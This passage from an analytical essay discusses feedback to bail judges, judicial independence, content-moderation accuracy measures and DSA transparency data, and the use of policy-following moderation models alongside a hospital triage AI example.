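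In a talk covered by The Brown Daily Herald (*Judges' awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities*, 2026), Dobbie did report results from a five-year experiment in two court systems. Many judges were wrong about their own release rates and the racial gap in them. Dobbie's team gave them training and accurate figures for their court and for themselves. The judges' beliefs became more accurate, but their decisions stayed the same and the racial gap remained. The article doesn't name the courts or give any numbers, so it isn't clear whether this was one of the registered trials or how small an effect it could have detected.

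The judges may have lacked a reason to change or a way to do it. Knowing the size of the racial gap doesn't help a judge decide which of tomorrow's defendants to release, and releasing someone who then commits a crime is still the only mistake that others will see. In Kentucky, judges changed their decisions when the law specified what to do in particular cases and shielded them from some of the blame. The Cochrane review of feedback to health professionals likewise found larger effects when the feedback came with a specific plan.

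Frequent feedback would also be noisy. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic city releases about 37 people every three months. If the true misconduct rate among people a judge releases is 16%, chance alone could easily produce a quarterly figure from about 5% to 27%. The feedback report should therefore include control limits.

### Does feedback threaten judicial independence?

Judges are supposed to decide each case on its facts and the law, without outside pressure. A judge who knows that someone is tallying their rulings may start to decide with the tally in mind. In 2003 the US Congress sought information on federal judges who gave sentences below the official guidelines, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that this could look like an attempt to intimidate them. In 2019 France made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyze, compare or predict their decisions.

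Public pressure appears to affect the sentences judges give. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that elected judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10% longer just before an election than just after one. If a newspaper ranked bail judges by how many of the people they released were arrested again, a judge could improve their ranking by detaining more people.

Supporters of feedback can reply that judicial independence protects judges from being told how to decide a case, and that giving them figures on hundreds of past cases doesn't do that. Higher courts already correct judges much more forcefully when they decide a case wrongly. In New South Wales, Australia, a judicial commission monitors sentences and gives courts statistics on them to make sentencing more consistent. Under the law that set up the commission, this work doesn't limit a court's discretion.

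This reply is convincing for private feedback if the courts control it and don't use it to decide pay, promotion or discipline. It is weaker for public report cards, which are meant to pressure judges. But if individual figures stay private, the public can't hold a judge accountable for a large and lasting racial gap. A court could publish its overall release rate, misconduct rate and racial gap, give judges their own figures in private, and have a senior judge discuss with them any gap too large to be due to chance.

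In the experiment that Dobbie described, judges who saw their own figures went on deciding as before. This should reassure judges who fear for their independence, but it also suggests that private feedback alone may not correct a pattern of unfair decisions.

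## Evidence from content moderation

The 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study decided about 38,000 bail cases in three and a half years. By comparison, TikTok reported 646 million moderation actions in the EU in eight months of 2024, or about 2.6 million a day, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026). *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical commercial moderator as reviewing hundreds of items a day, with only seconds for each. Rechecking all of TikTok's EU actions at 500 items per person per day would take more than 5,000 people, and they would not see any of the posts that TikTok left up.

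Platforms began to measure moderation in aggregate years ago, and many publish how many posts they acted against. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that such counts are hard to interpret. If a platform removes more hate speech than last year, its users may be posting more of it, its moderators may be catching a larger share, or its rules may have changed.

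### Prevalence, accuracy and appeals

Three other measures are more useful, though a platform can improve each of them without moderating any better.

| Measure | How a platform calculates it | How it can improve without better moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of sampled views that fall on violating content | The platform narrows its rules or deletes far too much |
| Accuracy by regrading | Share of sampled decisions that expert graders agree with | The graders share the system's mistakes |
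| Appeal reversal rate | Share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses | The platform grants fewer appeals |

Facebook estimates prevalence by having a sample of the content people saw labeled. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views are of hate speech, the prevalence is 0.2%, though with a sample this size the true figure could be from about 0.12% to 0.31%. Prevalence measures what the public is exposed to, so a post seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once, and a death threat that only its target reads barely affects the figure.

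Prevalence also leaves out wrongful removals. Meta cut back its automated detection in January 2025. It then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter to the first quarter of 2025, while the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Someone who saw only one of these figures could think that moderation had simply improved or got worse.

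Accuracy needs more than one number too. Suppose a platform has a million posts, and 10,000 of them break its rules.

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Left up | 2,800 | 989,200 | 992,000 |

The platform decided correctly on 99.6% of posts, but it would have scored 99% by removing nothing. Its precision (the share of removals that were correct) was 90%, and its recall (the share of violating posts it removed) was 72%. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for precision and recall, because wrongful removals restrict free expression and missed violations can expose people to discrimination.

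Graders can estimate precision from a few hundred removals. Estimating recall takes much more work, because they would have to read about 35,000 randomly chosen posts to find 100 violations among those the platform left up. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend a stratified sample that includes more of the posts a classifier rates as suspicious.

Now suppose users appeal 1,000 of the 8,000 removals and the platform reverses 300. That is 30% of appeals and 3.75% of removals, while the true share of wrongful removals is 10%. Neither figure is a good estimate of that share, because the users who appeal aren't a random sample.

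Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that the number of reversals is still useful as a minimum. If *R* is the number of removals that the platform reversed, and ε is the share of those reversals that it shouldn't have made, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × *R*

In their example, a platform removes a million posts and has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It later reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes. This holds no matter who appealed, because further appeals could only raise the minimum number of wrong removals.

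The calculation is valid only if each reversal concerns one of those million removals and the second reviewer applied the same standard to the same evidence. It can show that a platform fell short of its target, but it can't confirm that the platform met one, because users may not have appealed other wrongful removals. Confirmed reports of missed content similarly set an upper limit on recall. If the platform makes a million removals and later confirms that it missed 140,000 other violations, its recall is at most 88%, even if every removal was correct.

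Agarwal and colleagues also warn against raising an alarm when reversals exceed the largest number of wrongful removals consistent with the graders' sample. If moderation gets worse and the graders notice, that number rises too, so the alarm doesn't go off. When it does go off, the most likely reason is that the two sets of records cover different decisions. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real platforms' reversals would exceed their targets.

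### Douek and Klonick

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that the most important decisions in content moderation come when people design the system, before moderators review individual posts. In Douek's view, lawmakers and academics wrongly picture moderation as a kind of court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another. They therefore demand more rights for individual users, such as a right to appeal, and Douek calls the result "accountability theatre".

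Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) describes such a failure, in which a ban on mask advertisements also blocked volunteers who were making masks. One volunteer could appeal and get a post restored, but the same filter would block the next. Ari Waldman writes in a Jotwell review of Douek's article that restoring a post does not fix problems of training and institutional design. Douek's proposals include yearly moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, with a government agency to oversee them.

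Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that the scholarship Douek attacks doesn't exist. Douek bases the "standard picture" on eight works without explaining the choice, and several of them already describe moderation as a changing system of software, staff and outside pressure. Klonick had written in one of the eight, a 2018 article, that the vast majority of moderation was automatic. Klonick also objected that Douek never properly defines "systems thinking", and argued that any serious version would include individual decisions as parts of the system.

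Klonick also worries that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undermine protections users have only recently won, and that a government agency enforcing an undefined standard of "quality" could end up controlling speech. More reporting might also produce more theater, because people who know they are being watched can become better at hiding what they do.

Klonick may well be right about the earlier scholarship, but this doesn't weaken Douek's practical point, which Klonick largely accepts. Both think individual appeals often come too late and do little to change the system. They disagree mainly about whether a focus on appeals has held back other reforms and how much power to give the government.

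Appeals are worth keeping for two reasons. The first is fairness to the user. If a platform wrongly closes a shop owner's account, the owner may lose customers, even if 99% of its closures are right. The second is that an appeal can bring in information the platform's graders lack, such as the fact that a slur was a quotation.

Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that EU users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures over two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents this figure as a success for users' rights. The reversals are also evidence of a great many mistakes, though they don't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because the rate covers only contested decisions.

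Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

Organizations can use appeals to document a pattern. Courthouse News reports that groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium sent one dispute body large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic posts that platforms had left online. The body's decisions aren't binding, but a regulator could learn more from such a batch than from a single complaint.

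Appeals are a weaker source of evidence when users can't explain themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. Some groups also appeal less than others, so a system that relies on appeals protects those groups less.

### What the Digital Services Act makes visible

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders several ways to examine moderation. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.

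- Platforms send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. It gives the type of restriction, the grounds and whether software was involved, but doesn't include the post.
- They publish reports with indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, which the largest platforms must break down by official EU language.
- The largest platforms assess each year what risks they pose, for example to elections, and say how they are reducing them.
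- Independent auditors check the largest platforms' compliance every year.

*Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analyzed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU and its close partners. A single badly set rule can therefore affect users in about 30 countries at once.

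Tessa and colleagues used the database to test whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament election of June 2024. They collected 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms, covering March to October, although the totals they list for the individual platforms add up to only 1.33 billion. They looked for changes in how many actions the platforms took and how old the posts were when the platforms acted.

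Most platforms' activity rose slightly faster in the weeks after the vote, but Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change. The clearest exception was LinkedIn, which on September 11 acted against many comments for election misinformation, weeks after people posted them. The researchers could recognize this case only because LinkedIn used a specific label for harm to elections.

The other sudden changes are harder to interpret. Tessa and colleagues linked some of them to world events, such as new sanctions on Belarus and the global computer failure of July 19. These explanations are weak, because in eight months of news almost any date will be close to some major event.

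The lack of change conflicts with the platforms' own risk assessments, which described special election measures. The platforms may have done less than they claimed, taken steps that don't produce statements of reasons, or used categories too broad to reveal the difference. The database can't show which explanation is right, partly because of its poor quality.

| What Tessa and colleagues checked | What they found |
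|---|---|
| Use of the vague category "scope of platform service" | 42.7% on average in the database's first 100 days and 41.0% a year later |
| Optional fields | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled them in |
| Dates | TikTok sent over 12,000 statements in one day saying it had moderated posts before their publication |
| X's entries | 99% of decisions entirely manual, yet no delay between posting and action |

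X's figures are implausible because most of its entries concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people can't easily find by hand the moment they appear. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also found that platforms often cite their terms of service without saying which term a user broke, and seldom explain why content was illegal.

The other documents are also hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, who checked Instagram's transparency reports against its database entries, risk assessment and independent audit. They treated discrepancies as reasons to investigate rather than proof of bad moderation. They also found platforms report accuracy under labels that aren't equivalent, such as "automation overturn rate" and "specific accuracy".

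The EU has since introduced a standard template for platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method behind each figure. But a platform can still calculate accuracy from its appeals, so it could raise the figure by granting fewer of them. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so there may be no agreed standard for judging whether 90% precision is a failure. The hospital's doctors can say that the AI has failed if its miss rate exceeds 1%, because they agreed on that limit beforehand.

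### Rules for when a model may act alone

Moderators can also decide in advance which posts a model may handle by itself. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 online workers. The researchers had trained a model to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia. Half the participants worked with new Wikipedia comments, and the other half with comments from Reddit, where the model was much less accurate.

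Participants searched the comments for a word, checked how the model had classified the results, and judged whether to trust it on comments containing that word. Each wrote at least ten rules about when to trust the model. The model could then report a comment only if it classified the comment as toxic and the comment contained one of the chosen words. A comparison group wrote plain keyword rules, much as volunteer moderators on Reddit already do. These rules reported every comment containing the keyword.

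Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2. They gained ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless comments their rules reported. They therefore had to find words that were both common and reliable signs of toxicity.

On both sites, the model was more precise with people's rules than without them. On Wikipedia, the model with rules also beat plain keywords. One good rule for Wikipedia was the word "you", because the model could distinguish an insult from an ordinary remark, which a keyword filter can't do.

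On Reddit, the combination was no better than plain keywords. It was even less precise when participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. The list helped them write rules faster, but it seems to have led them to choose common words without checking how well the model handled them.

Lai and colleagues measured what share of the reported comments were toxic, but not how many toxic comments the rules missed. That measure may suit volunteer moderators who can't read everything, but not a hospital, where missed cases matter most. The participants weren't moderators and spent only about ten minutes on the task. Experts might write better rules, though Lai and colleagues didn't test this.

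At the hospital, the doctors might let the AI act alone on skin letters and read all the other letters it marks routine. In a week with 400 routine skin letters and a miss rate of 0.5%, the AI would delay two urgent patients. Reading the other 500 letters would take the doctors 25 hours. They would still need to read a random sample of skin letters to check whether the AI was still accurate enough to act alone on them.

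### Models that follow a written policy

An ordinary moderation model learns from thousands of labeled posts, so a platform that changes its rules has to relabel posts and retrain the model. Newer models take the written policy as input along with each post. A policy expert can therefore change the model's behavior by editing the policy.

1. The expert writes definitions, exceptions and examples of what to remove and what to leave up.
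2. The model applies this policy to a reference set of posts.
3. The expert reads the posts on which the model disagrees with the agreed answers, and decides whether the policy, the model or the answer is at fault.
4. After each edit, the model goes through the whole set again, including the posts it got right before.

OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. In OpenAI's own test, the model received several policies with each post and had to give the right answer under all of them. The larger version did this 46% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The test is demanding, because a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

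Smaller models can learn to follow policies too. CoPE has nine billion parameters, and its developers trained it on the same posts under conflicting policies, so that the correct answer depended on the policy. They reported in 2025 that it was at least as accurate as far larger models in seven areas of harm. The developers have an interest in CoPE's success, and a platform would have to test the model on the platform's own policies.

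A policy that works in English may not work as well in other languages. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content, partly because the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A model that applies a written policy doesn't need a separate classifier for each language, but it may still handle some languages better than others.

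An overall accuracy figure would barely show such a difference, because a random sample contains few posts in the smaller languages. The platform could instead give the model the same test posts in every language and compare its decisions. Slang and insults often don't translate, so native speakers should add their own test posts.

Editing a policy can also have side effects. In 2025, Konstantina Palla and colleagues at Spotify wrote that one of the main problems with this approach is that models are sensitive to how a written policy is structured and formatted. An expert who only turns a paragraph into a list could therefore change some of the model's decisions.

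Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 test posts correctly. The expert adds an exception for people who quote a slur to condemn it. The model now gets 30 more posts right but 18 others wrong, so accuracy rises from 92% to 93.2%. Only the 48 posts whose results changed are evidence of the edit's effect. If the edit were equally likely to correct a post or introduce a mistake, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in nine. And if 15 of the 18 new mistakes are threats that the model now classifies as quotations, the expert should reject the edit even though overall accuracy has improved.

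The same could happen if the hospital's AI read the doctors' rules directly. The rule that letters with too little information count as urgent might also lead it to mark short but clear letters urgent. Before using the new wording, the doctors should resubmit old letters, as they did when the AI marked 14% urgent, and read every letter the AI now sorts differently.
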